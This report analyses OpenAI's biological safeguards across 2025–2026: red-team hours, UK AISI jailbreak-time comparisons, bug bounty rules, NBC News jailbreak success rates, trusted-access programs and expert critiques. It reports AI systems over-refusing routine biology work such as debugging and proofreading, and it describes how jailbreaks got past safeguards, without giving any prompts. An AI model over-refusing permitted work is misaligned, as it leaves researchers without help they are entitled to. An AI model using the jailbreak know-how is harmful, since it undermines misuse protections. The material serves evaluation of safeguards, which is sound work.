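It is also hard to tell from OpenAI's figures how much testing was done in total. Five days after GPT-5's release, CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quoted the system card as reporting more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. The card now gives more than 5,000 hours. That total covers violent attacks and computer security as well as biology, but in September OpenAI cited 5,000 hours when describing the tests of its biological safeguards. OpenAI published hours for only two biology campaigns, FAR.AI's and the one with 19 biologists, which add up to about 460 hours. It is unclear how much time the other biology campaigns took.

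By 2026, some outside testers were publishing less flattering results under their own names. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts in its pre-release tests. The best models, which combined safety training with filters around the model, refused more than 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts, so it was rarely too cautious. OpenAI's own test summaries do not always compare its models with competitors' this directly.

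### What does a patched weakness show?

After the release of ChatGPT agent, Stein-Perlman pointed out that the red-teaming results describe the system before OpenAI fixed the weaknesses testers found. They don't show how hard it would be to find a weakness in the repaired system.

The raw counts also depend on how hard testers looked. FAR.AI came closer to a complete bypass of GPT-5 than of ChatGPT agent, but it spent twice as long on GPT-5 and attacked a different target, the API, so the results don't show that GPT-5 had weaker safeguards. In 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warned that passing a test shows only that a model withstood the specific attacks in it. For some models, jailbreaking expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks found by about ten.

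One way to estimate the number of undiscovered weaknesses is to compare what separate teams find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population by trapping twice and counting how many animals they catch both times. If one team finds *a* jailbreaks, another finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, then

estimated total = (a × b) / m

If one team finds seven jailbreaks and another finds four, with two in common, the estimated total is 7 × 4 / 2 = 14. The teams have found nine different jailbreaks, so about five remain unknown. If they had only one in common, the estimate would rise to 28, with 18 unknown. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish how much its testers' findings overlapped.

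The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. But both teams would probably find the easiest ones, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate would still be more useful than a list of patches, and publishing the overlap would give attackers little help.

OpenAI's rules also limited what the testers could find. UK AISI looked for violations of OpenAI's policy on biological misuse, and for ChatGPT agent the two institutes worked with questions that OpenAI had supplied. This is a good way to test whether the safeguards enforce the policy, but a poor way to find dangerous content that the policy doesn't cover. UK AISI later reported that, even within one category of misuse, some unnamed systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

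The testing still matters for OpenAI's argument, because without it OpenAI would have released ChatGPT agent with seven undiscovered universal attacks. The tests also give some support to the claim that most attackers would be flagged long before they succeeded. They give much less support to OpenAI's claim that users "cannot cause severe harm" with the safeguards in place, since UK AISI got past every layer of the system that OpenAI was about to release.

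### How long do biological safeguards hold?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems and includes figures on how much work it takes to break safeguards. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, but some jailbreaks took far longer to find than others.

The measure is how long an expert needs to find a reliable universal jailbreak. The institute did not name the models or companies in the comparisons below.

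| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| The same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

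The 40-fold increase is the best-known result. For the older system, an expert only had to find and apply a public attack, which succeeded 98% of the time. For the newer one, the expert had to develop a new and complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The 40-fold figure comes from just these two systems, though the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made it sound like a general trend by presenting it as progress "between model generations". UK AISI's other comparisons show that some recent models were still easy to break.

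In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of UK AISI named ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, along with safeguards from Anthropic, as examples of his team's recent work. He didn't connect any of the times to a particular product, so the stronger system may not have been one of OpenAI's, and the times can't be used as scores for OpenAI's safeguards.

The figures do support OpenAI's decision to build special protections for biology. The institute attributed the progress to companies' investment in defenses rather than to smarter models. In data from a public competition that covered many kinds of harmful request, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attacks. The gap on the same model between five hours for biology and ten minutes for other subjects also supports the institute's explanation. Given that gap, a company's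 success in biology is weak evidence of how well it prevents other kinds of misuse.

The institute expected a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its experts took to get past the safeguard against mass-casualty weapons. However, a novice in biology might be skilled at breaking AI systems, or might use a jailbreak that someone else had found and shared, as the expert did with the older system. In either case, how quickly the company notices the jailbreak and repairs the system matters more.

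Attack time depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and Davies himself called it a "pretty rough metric". The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a model's willingness to answer may not be a good measure of risk either, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. A jailbreak that works 89% of the time therefore doesn't give a novice an 89% chance of getting useful help.

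The institute argues for stronger safeguards mainly because protecting the leading companies' models gives governments and scientists more time to prepare other defenses. Developing a model with a given ability becomes cheaper every year, so eventually someone will offer a dangerous ability without good protection. On this view, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if experts can break it, as long as it keeps most people from misusing the most capable systems until then.

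How much time it gains also depends on the attackers. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thought companies were still a long way from solving the problem. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate more of the search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one will become a less useful measure of a system's security.

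## What have the bug bounties and other tests since release shown?

OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first approved researcher who could defeat the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent with a single prompt, and later made the same offer for GPT-5. It has not announced whether anyone succeeded, so the bounties have added little to the public evidence. Journalists and security companies have published more evidence. In one set of tests, GPT-5 refused every harmful request, while a smaller version complied about half the time.

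### The rules of the bounties

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened on the day ChatGPT agent came out, and the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed a few weeks later. In each, OpenAI set ten questions about biological and chemical safety. To win the main prize, a researcher had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten in a new chat with no earlier messages. OpenAI offered a smaller prize to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts, and could also pay for partial successes.

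OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had a narrower task and covered only Codex Desktop, an app for the company's coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private program and doubled the main reward.

| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Standing program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications opened | 17 July 2025 | 25 August 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| Testing | From 29 July 2025 | From 16 September 2025 | Until 27 July 2026 | Ongoing |
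| Target | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | GPT-5.6 and later frontier models |
| Questions | Ten, biology and chemistry | Ten, biology and chemistry | Five, biology | Number not given |
| Must avoid moderation | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Reward for one universal prompt | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, later $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Reward for several prompts | $10,000 | $10,000 | No fixed prize | No fixed prize |

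All four required an application or invitation and a non-disclosure agreement.

The GPT-5 rules added that the prompt had to work "without prompting moderation", which presumably means without setting off OpenAI's filters or alerts. Under the July rules, a prompt that produced ten answers could have won even if it set off an alert. The change made the bounty a better test of OpenAI's claim that it would notice a successful attacker. But the condition seems to apply only to the winning prompt. A researcher could set off dozens of alerts while developing that prompt and still win, so the bounty does not show whether OpenAI would have banned a real attacker before they found one that worked.

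The rules also gave the target only as "GPT-5", without specifying which of its models counted. A jailbreak of the fast model, gpt-5-main, would probably have been easier to find than one of gpt-5-thinking, but much less worrying.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it cited its bounty program as one reason for accepting the risk of undiscovered jailbreaks. Testing in GPT-5's own bounty began 40 days after the release. In the meantime, researchers in the ChatGPT agent bounty may have been attacking the same filters on a different model.

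### Why OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks because it assumes that an attacker needs many answers. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents this assumption as a hypothesis and says that the company is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of defense.

The bounty questions imitate a project with several stages. In July 2025, OpenAI described them as a "ladder" of steps for a researcher to complete with a single strategy.

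However, a jailbreak can be dangerous without being good enough to win a bounty. If a prompt has the same independent chance of working on each question, and a researcher gets one try per question, the chance of winning falls quickly as the prompt becomes less reliable.

| Chance of working on each question | Chance of clearing all ten | Chance of clearing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
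| 80% | 11% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3% |

A prompt that worked half the time would almost never win the 2025 prize. An attacker who could keep trying would still get ten answers in about 20 attempts, though the failures might attract attention. OpenAI did not publish how many tries it allowed, and more tries would improve a researcher's chances. The smaller awards may have encouraged people to report unreliable prompts, but OpenAI did not promise to pay those awards.

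### What the prizes leave out

The bounties are a poor test of whether someone could slowly piece together dangerous information from harmless-looking answers. Entrants have to get answers to a fixed set of forbidden questions, which this kind of attacker would try to avoid asking. The 2025 prize for using several prompts came a little closer to testing this, but OpenAI dropped that prize in 2026.

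OpenAI has other ways of looking for this kind of misuse. It wrote in July 2026 that automated systems search across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be clear from any single moment. To test those systems, OpenAI could pay people to assemble a harmless substitute for a dangerous protocol over several weeks, and measure how many of them the systems caught and how soon. This test would take longer than a jailbreak contest but would match OpenAI's account of the threat more closely.

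The bounties also don't account for an expert who needs only one answer. They probably miss some of the most skilled attackers too, because people who break AI models for fun may not want to give their names, describe their plans and promise to keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI still has good reason to vet applicants, since it would otherwise be inviting strangers to practice getting answers about weapons.

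Money may also limit participation. In 2025 OpenAI offered the full prize only to the first person to succeed, so a researcher could work for weeks and get nothing. OpenAI's general bug bounty, by comparison, pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the biology reward, although few findings are likely to earn the maximum.

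OpenAI now automates much of its own search for jailbreaks. It spent more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to continue after release. Even at an assumed price of $1 an hour, this would have cost as much as 14 of the new $50,000 rewards. But OpenAI judged the jailbreaks it found by how well they worked on cybersecurity tasks, so the published results provide little evidence about biology.

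### No published results

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced a winner, an award or the number of participants for any of its biology bounties. It gave no results when it doubled the reward, or in the account of its safeguards that it published with GPT-5.6 the same day.

The rule changes don't reveal much either. OpenAI may have halved the number of questions and later raised the reward because nobody had won. It may also have raised the reward because someone had won and it wanted more reports, or because newer models made a jailbreak more dangerous.

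The non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications with OpenAI. There are strong security reasons to keep the prompts and answers secret. A working prompt could help an attacker before OpenAI fixes the weakness, and might work on another company's model afterward. The answers could be dangerous, and the questions might show which steps OpenAI considers most important to block.

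The case for hiding the overall outcome is much weaker. OpenAI could publish how many people took part, how long they worked, whether it paid a prize and how quickly it fixed what they found. Announcing that someone had won might encourage others to look for a similar jailbreak, but OpenAI had already disclosed that UK AISI found one that got past every layer of GPT-5's defenses.

A few such figures would let outsiders learn something even from failed attempts. Suppose 20 researchers had each spent ten hours on the challenge and none had succeeded. If every hour carried the same chance of success, those 200 hours would suggest, with 95% confidence, that researchers like these needed more than about 67 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. Without the hours, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were strong or few people seriously tried to break them.

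The confidentiality agreement also apparently prevents participants from publicly correcting OpenAI's account, for example by saying that the company wrongly rejected a jailbreak or failed to fix one.

Other testing arrangements allow more openness. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that an early version of the model with its biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio disclosed the weakness, how serious it was and whether OpenAI fixed it, without explaining how to exploit it, and OpenAI could do the same for its bounties.

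### NBC News' tests

Journalists could test the released models without signing an agreement. In October 2025, NBC News reported the results of trying one jailbreak on several OpenAI models (*ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*). The harmful requests covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as subjects such as explosives and fraud.

| Model | How often the jailbreak worked | OpenAI's position on the model |
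|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 tests | Treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology |
| gpt-5-mini | 49% | Promised biological monitoring for one of two possible models |
| o4-mini | 93% | Found below High in April 2025 |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 243 of 250 tests (97.2%) | Released for anyone to download and run |

The result for GPT-5 is encouraging but comes from a small test. If the jailbreak really worked 14% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 20 attempts. The test also used only one jailbreak, and others might have worked better. When NBC News tried the same jailbreak on the latest models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, they refused to provide information on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but a test of one jailbreak doesn't show that they were safer overall.

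The result for gpt-5-mini is more troubling because ordinary users could reach a small model without choosing it. NBC News reported that ChatGPT switched users to gpt-5-mini when they reached their limit, which was ten messages in five hours for free users. That description fits both gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI monitored for dangerous biology, and gpt-5-main-mini, which it had not promised to monitor.

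Even if the tested model was the monitored one, the 49% does not measure the biological safeguards. NBC News did not publish separate figures for biology, and OpenAI designed the biological filters to ignore requests about other subjects, such as bombs or bank fraud. NBC News obtained hundreds of answers, some of which concerned biology, including steps for making a pathogen, but it did not say which models produced them.

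This jailbreak also shows how a bounty could miss a serious weakness. With a 49% success rate per question on gpt-5-mini, it would have had less than a one-in-1,000 chance of getting answers to all ten questions with one try at each. Yet someone using it repeatedly would have gotten an answer about half the time.

Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC News. Many of the steps seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together as a complete set of instructions. She did not review gpt-5-mini's answers, which may have been better or worse.

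NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI after the company asked the public in August to report weaknesses. A spokesperson replied that requests for help with mass harm broke OpenAI's rules, and that the company might ban people who kept making them. OpenAI also said it was constantly refining its models and regularly held challenges to find vulnerabilities. NBC News did not publish the prompt because OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the problem in several of the models.

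OpenAI's reply is least reassuring for the two gpt-oss models, because people can run them on their own computers. OpenAI cannot see what those users ask, ban them or repair their copies of the model, all of which it could do for gpt-5-mini.

### Other tests and real use

Two security companies got past GPT-5's general safety training within days of its release. Tenable reported that it took less than 24 hours to get detailed instructions for an explosive. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) reports that NeuralTrust got instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Both companies benefit from publicity about such weaknesses, but their results are plausible because UK AISI also found ways around GPT-5's training. The results are weak evidence about biology, where a second layer of filters checks the model's answers.

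According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers in real use after GPT-5's release. Pearl recounts that experts on biology and terrorism reviewed conversations in which users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Those answers may have been about poisons rather than the infectious agents that OpenAI worried about most.

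OpenAI told the Journal that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information, and that it refers credible threats to the police. The account suspensions support this only partly, since some users had already received instructions. The articles differ on whether these requests all came in the summer of 2025 or continued afterward, so some may predate GPT-5 and its safeguards. No one outside OpenAI can calculate a failure rate, because the reports don't give the number of dangerous requests the safeguards blocked, and nobody knows how many they missed.

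## Could life scientists get a less restricted model?

In 2025 OpenAI promised vetted institutions a version of its models that would answer detailed questions about dual-use biology. It does not appear to have announced the opening of this program. But in April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for approved life science organizations, and other routes followed. Researchers who pay for their own accounts still seem to have no way to apply individually.

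OpenAI's default models withhold detailed laboratory protocols even from vaccine developers. OpenAI acknowledged on a help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### The program promised in 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was developing rules for giving vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models" so they could develop diagnostics and countermeasures. A month later it described the plan more modestly, as a "less restricted version" of ChatGPT agent for trusted customers in areas such as biodefense. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it extended the plan to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini and named it the Life Science Research Special Access Program.

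Under this program, an approved virologist could ask why a virus had stopped growing in the laboratory and get a detailed diagnosis instead of a general explanation. OpenAI would still block help with weaponization. It would judge applicants on their biosafety and security controls and their intended use of the model, but it published no minimum standard for either.

OpenAI wrote in both system cards that it was still building the program. According to its help page, the program is limited to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which can request an application from their account representative. In mid-2026 OpenAI still wrote on that page that it was building the program, but it also explained what customers get "when we grant access", so some institutions may have joined without an announcement. OpenAI does not seem to have published an opening date, the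 number of institutions it admitted or any account of how they used the models.

### The routes that opened in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, nine months after it put the High safeguards on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. At first, only organizations in the United States with Enterprise contracts qualified. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users. The application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, also requires a government ID check and a named person accountable for safety.

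Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reports that Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's product lead for life sciences, told reporters the company was limiting access to the model to get the most use out of it while reducing the potential for misuse.

OpenAI relaxed its usual safeguards considerably for these customers. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, explains that the company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time. Instead, OpenAI relied mainly on vetting. It still trained the model to refuse malicious requests for meaningful help making a biological weapon, and it looked for signs of misuse and could revoke access.

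GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was also better than GPT-5.5 at some research tasks. It scored 63.2%, compared with GPT-5.5's 55.8%, on a test of how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the results. But it did worse than GPT-5.5 on the virology troubleshooting test, and OpenAI had not specifically trained it in virology. Its main advantage for a virologist may be that it refuses fewer questions.

In May OpenAI added a program for defenses against outbreaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for developers and separate access for selected US government bodies and allied partners. The first participants included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines against epidemics. Academic teams, nonprofits and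 small companies can apply for free use of the model through the API, and OpenAI favors projects with a clear plan to share their results, according to its application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026), OpenAI promised to expand access for public health agencies, national laboratories and other "trusted defenders", but excluded dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible.

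By the summer, organizations could also apply to use OpenAI's main models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics and supervised teaching among the uses it may approve. GPT-Rosalind became available to eligible organizations worldwide in September. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories.

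The table shows the main routes as of November 2026, including the two access tiers described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

| Route | Models | Who can apply | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program, announced in 2025 | Less restricted ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 reasoning models | Select institutions with service agreements | Request through an account representative |
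| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's main models | Vetted organizations | OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion |
| Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5 | Organizations with Enterprise or Business agreements | Stricter monitoring than the Research tier |
| Rosalind Research | Research versions of Rosalind 5.5 and GPT-6 Rosalind | The same organizations, after further review | Internal use only; separate approval for the API |
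| Rosalind Academic Plan | GPT-Rosalind | Laboratories at US universities | The head of the laboratory or a designated lead applies; no API access |
| Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind | Qualified teams worldwide | Free API use for defensive projects |

OpenAI has not said whether any of these replaced the 2025 program. It did not mention that program when it announced GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense, and in June it called those two the "first implementation" of its biodefense strategy. Trusted Access for Biology Research looks most like a successor, because it covers the company's main models, as the 2025 program was meant to. GPT-Rosalind goes further, since it is a model trained specifically for the life sciences.

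### What researchers reported

Most of the complaints about blocked research date from 2026 and concern newer models than GPT-5. In July, csernab wrote on OpenAI's user forum, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, that ChatGPT and Codex had often blocked routine work such as debugging code and summarizing papers since GPT-5.6 came out. In place of an answer, a notice invited eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access.

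Users described similar problems in another forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. One left Codex working overnight before a deadline and found it had stopped. The same user had reported essentially the same problem about a year earlier, around GPT-5's release, when OpenAI's safeguards were blocking laboratory protocols with "actionable steps". A virologist in Taiwan could not get an answer about whether the acidity inside infected cells changes as a virus replicates, and another user could not get a finished manuscript proofread.

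Outsiders cannot verify these anonymous accounts, and people whose work goes smoothly have little reason to post. The accounts show what kind of work the safeguards can interrupt, but not how often that happens.

They also seem to conflict with SecureBio's pre-release tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol responded correctly to 99% of safe prompts. One possible explanation is that a long task gives the safeguards many chances to make a mistake. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly stopped, a 50-step task would have about a 40% chance of being interrupted. The filters on the released product may also have been stricter than those SecureBio tested.

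OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra avoids unnecessary refusals better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but that result is not specific to biology. A diabetes researcher in the second forum thread complained that Astra paused for extra checks at every turn and occasionally blocked harmless requests.

*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (2026), by Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, measures how often models refuse 61 legitimate research tasks, adapted from published work, and 46 fictional tasks that look like real research but conceal a risk. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, models refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed threats. When the researchers simply told models to do the work, the models refused legitimate research more often than the threats.

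If that pattern holds in real use, the models inconvenience scientists without adding much safety. But the ranges cover models from more than one company, so they do not show how well OpenAI's models perform. The fictional tasks were also deliberately hard to recognize as dangerous, and a real attacker's request might be more obvious.

A single refusal rate can hide this kind of failure, because a model that refuses a third of biology questions could be refusing the most dangerous third or a random third. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 47 sets of three prompts. Within each set, the prompts have the same framing but different levels of biological risk, so the results can show whether a model is responding to the danger or only to the subject.

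Much of the work described in the forum complaints, such as proofreading and diabetes research, should not require special access. More accurate filters would help these users more than a larger vetting program would. Vetting is better suited to researchers who need the detailed protocols that OpenAI withholds on purpose.

### Who gets left out

The entry requirements favor large institutions. OpenAI asks applicants to Trusted Access for Biology Research about channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. A drug company probably has all of these already, but a five-person laboratory may not. Customers must also agree to cover certain costs if someone sues OpenAI because the customer broke the terms. Government bodies are exempt if the law prohibits them from agreeing to this.

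Researchers outside the United States have had fewer options. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind for US organizations, extended access to some allied government partners and biodefense groups from May, and made it generally available to eligible organizations abroad in September. The Academic Plan still covers only US universities. The virologist in Taiwan wrote that their university had no institutional account and no budget for one, so researchers paid for ChatGPT themselves. Rosalind Biodefense is open to applicants worldwide, but only for defensive projects.

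Even in the United States, a researcher may not have the right kind of account. An immunology PhD student wrote that the restrictions affected half of their work and that they could not apply as an individual, even though they had already given OpenAI proof of identity. The student suggested a yearly check of a researcher's background, academic record and publications.

Such a check could show that someone is a real scientist, but not that anyone supervises their work or would notice if a thief took over their account. OpenAI could allow for this by giving verified individuals less sensitive help and reserving the most detailed protocols for institutions. It already varies access in this way between its two Rosalind tiers.

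These programs also give a private company considerable influence over who can use a valuable research tool. OpenAI decides whether a project has a clear public benefit and whether an applicant's institution is well enough run, and the terms for its main models offer no independent appeal. It does not give detailed feedback to applicants it rejects for Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to choose its customers carefully, since it would share responsibility for a disaster. But a scientist it wrongly rejects may not learn why, and could fall behind competitors who have access.

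### How much risk does vetting remove?

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI called the added risk from its access program "minimal" because of the program's vetting and strict conditions. The program had not yet opened, so OpenAI was predicting how well the vetting would work.

Vetting works best against outsiders who pretend to be scientists. A dishonest employee of a real institution is harder to stop, because their identity, training and reasons for asking may all look legitimate. Such an employee is also likely to be an expert, while the High threshold concerns novices.

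A stolen account, by contrast, could give a novice the detailed help that OpenAI withholds from the public. The chance of this grows with the number of users. If OpenAI approved 100 organizations with 50 users each, and thieves took over one account in 1,000 every year, they would get five accounts a year, however carefully OpenAI had vetted the organizations. Most of the thieves would probably have no interest in biology, but one who did would be using an account that OpenAI had reason to trust.

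OpenAI requires customers to report suspected unauthorized access or misuse within 24 hours. This helps only after the customer notices the problem, and someone with stolen access could get a dangerous answer in minutes. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no automated monitor to block that answer, so OpenAI would have had to catch the misuse afterward. A real-time monitor that blocked only help with weaponization could reduce this risk while taking little away from legitimate researchers. OpenAI's 2025 plan had promised to keep blocking such help even for approved customers.

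## How did biosecurity experts and critics respond?

Most of the AI safety and biosecurity specialists who commented on the designations praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of the danger. They were less sure that the safeguards would hold, that outsiders could check them, or that companies should make such decisions alone. Other experts doubted the danger because they thought a lack of laboratory skill was a much bigger obstacle to making biological weapons than a lack of information.

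### Praise for acting early

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, gave the most favorable response. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, NTI consultant Nikki Teran recommended OpenAI's approach as a model for other developers. She praised the company for treating the agent as High capability without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card, and inviting outsiders to attack the safeguards. She also welcomed a July meeting at which OpenAI discussed biodefense with government researchers and nonprofits.

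Teran accepted OpenAI's argument that an attacker would need weeks or months of help, which would give the company time to notice. She described this as a finding of OpenAI's research, which OpenAI has not published. Her support suggests the claim seems plausible to a specialist but does not independently confirm it.

She also wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the coming months. She listed several open questions, and more than a year later, OpenAI has answered some better than others.

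| Teran's question | What has emerged since |
|---|---|
| How well will the safeguards resist jailbreaks? | UK AISI got past every layer of GPT-5's protections before release, and OpenAI has published no bounty results |
| How will trusted access balance research and security? | Approved organizations got GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, but researchers with only personal accounts still seem unable to apply |
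| How will OpenAI vet researchers? | Its 2026 entry requirements include an ID check and a named person accountable for safety |
| How quickly can OpenAI stop a malicious user? | Reviewers banned every active red teamer in a two-day test, but OpenAI has published no times for real users |

NTI's later *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) was more mixed. Based on interviews, it found that model safeguards often hindered legitimate work. It also noted reports that unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model reserved for vetted cybersecurity partners, within days of its announcement. OpenAI's programs for biologists also depend on limiting access to vetted users.

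Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, also welcomed the July decision. He argued that a company should use safeguards when it might need them, without waiting for proof. He thought people might dismiss Anthropic's similar decision in May as paranoia or salesmanship, but could not plausibly say the same of OpenAI's.

Mowshowitz also rejected the idea that precautions were a mistake if nothing went wrong. He was right, but this also means a year without an attack is little evidence that the safeguards worked. He found it hard to verify how effective OpenAI's efforts were and doubted that the same approach would be enough for later models.

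### Would the safeguards hold?

Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that AI companies had changed the basis of their safety claims within three months. They had previously said their models lacked dangerous abilities. By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their best models might have such abilities in biology, so their safety claims now depended on preventing misuse and theft.

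He compared how well the four companies supported those claims.

| Company | Preventing misuse by users | Preventing theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan and the best evidence of the four | Adequate if its claims are true, but they exclude many insiders |
| OpenAI | Reasonable plan and decent evidence | Nothing substantive published |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Credible claims, but the level seems too low |
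| xAI | Dubious claims | Very implausible claims |

Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's evidence showed that its safeguards against misuse were fairly robust, but was not a complete argument that the models were safe. In July he had said the weakest assumption was that users could not keep jailbreaking the system. He also doubted that bans would work, because he expected banned users to open other accounts.

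In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-5's red-teaming results would not be good enough against someone with unlimited independent attempts, but that they looked fairly good if OpenAI flagged the failures and attackers could not easily get new accounts.

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on how quickly OpenAI bans them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of attempts succeed and an attacker needs ten answers, which would take about 1,000 attempts. If OpenAI banned each account after 20 attempts, the attacker would need about 50 accounts. If it took 200 attempts, the attacker would need about five. With a reliable universal jailbreak, the attacker might need only one account.

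UK AISI later found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, which supports Stein-Perlman's doubt about jailbreaks, at least for expert attackers. He had also found it unclear whether some companies kept their protections on all the time, and OpenAI's system card did not settle this for gpt-5-main.

According to *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, the New York Times reported in April 2026 on chats shared by scientists in which ChatGPT and rival chatbots gave information relevant to biological attacks. An expert considered some of it too dangerous to publish. At least some harmful material therefore got through, but a few selected chats are not enough to determine how often that happened or whether a novice could have used the answers.

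### Did OpenAI test GPT-5 hard enough?

In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz recounts criticism of the capability tests from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler pointed out that OpenAI had tested its weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download, more rigorously than GPT-5. OpenAI had given one of those models extra biology training to see how dangerous someone could make it, but had not done the same with GPT-5. Adler suggested this might be one reason OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 had High biological capability.

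OpenAI had a reason to treat the models differently. Anyone can retrain a downloaded model, but an outsider could retrain GPT-5 only with OpenAI's permission or by stealing it. Mowshowitz understood the distinction but still wanted OpenAI to run the test before letting customers fine-tune GPT-5, if not sooner.

Adler's criticism seems fair. A higher score after extra training would not have been definitive either, but it could have shown that "on the cusp" was an underestimate.

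### Can outsiders check the claims?

Stein-Perlman's strongest criticism was about model theft. He used a five-level security scale on which the third level should stop criminal groups and the fifth should stop states. He considered the third level appropriate for models like GPT-5, because criminals who stole one might publish it. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above the second level.

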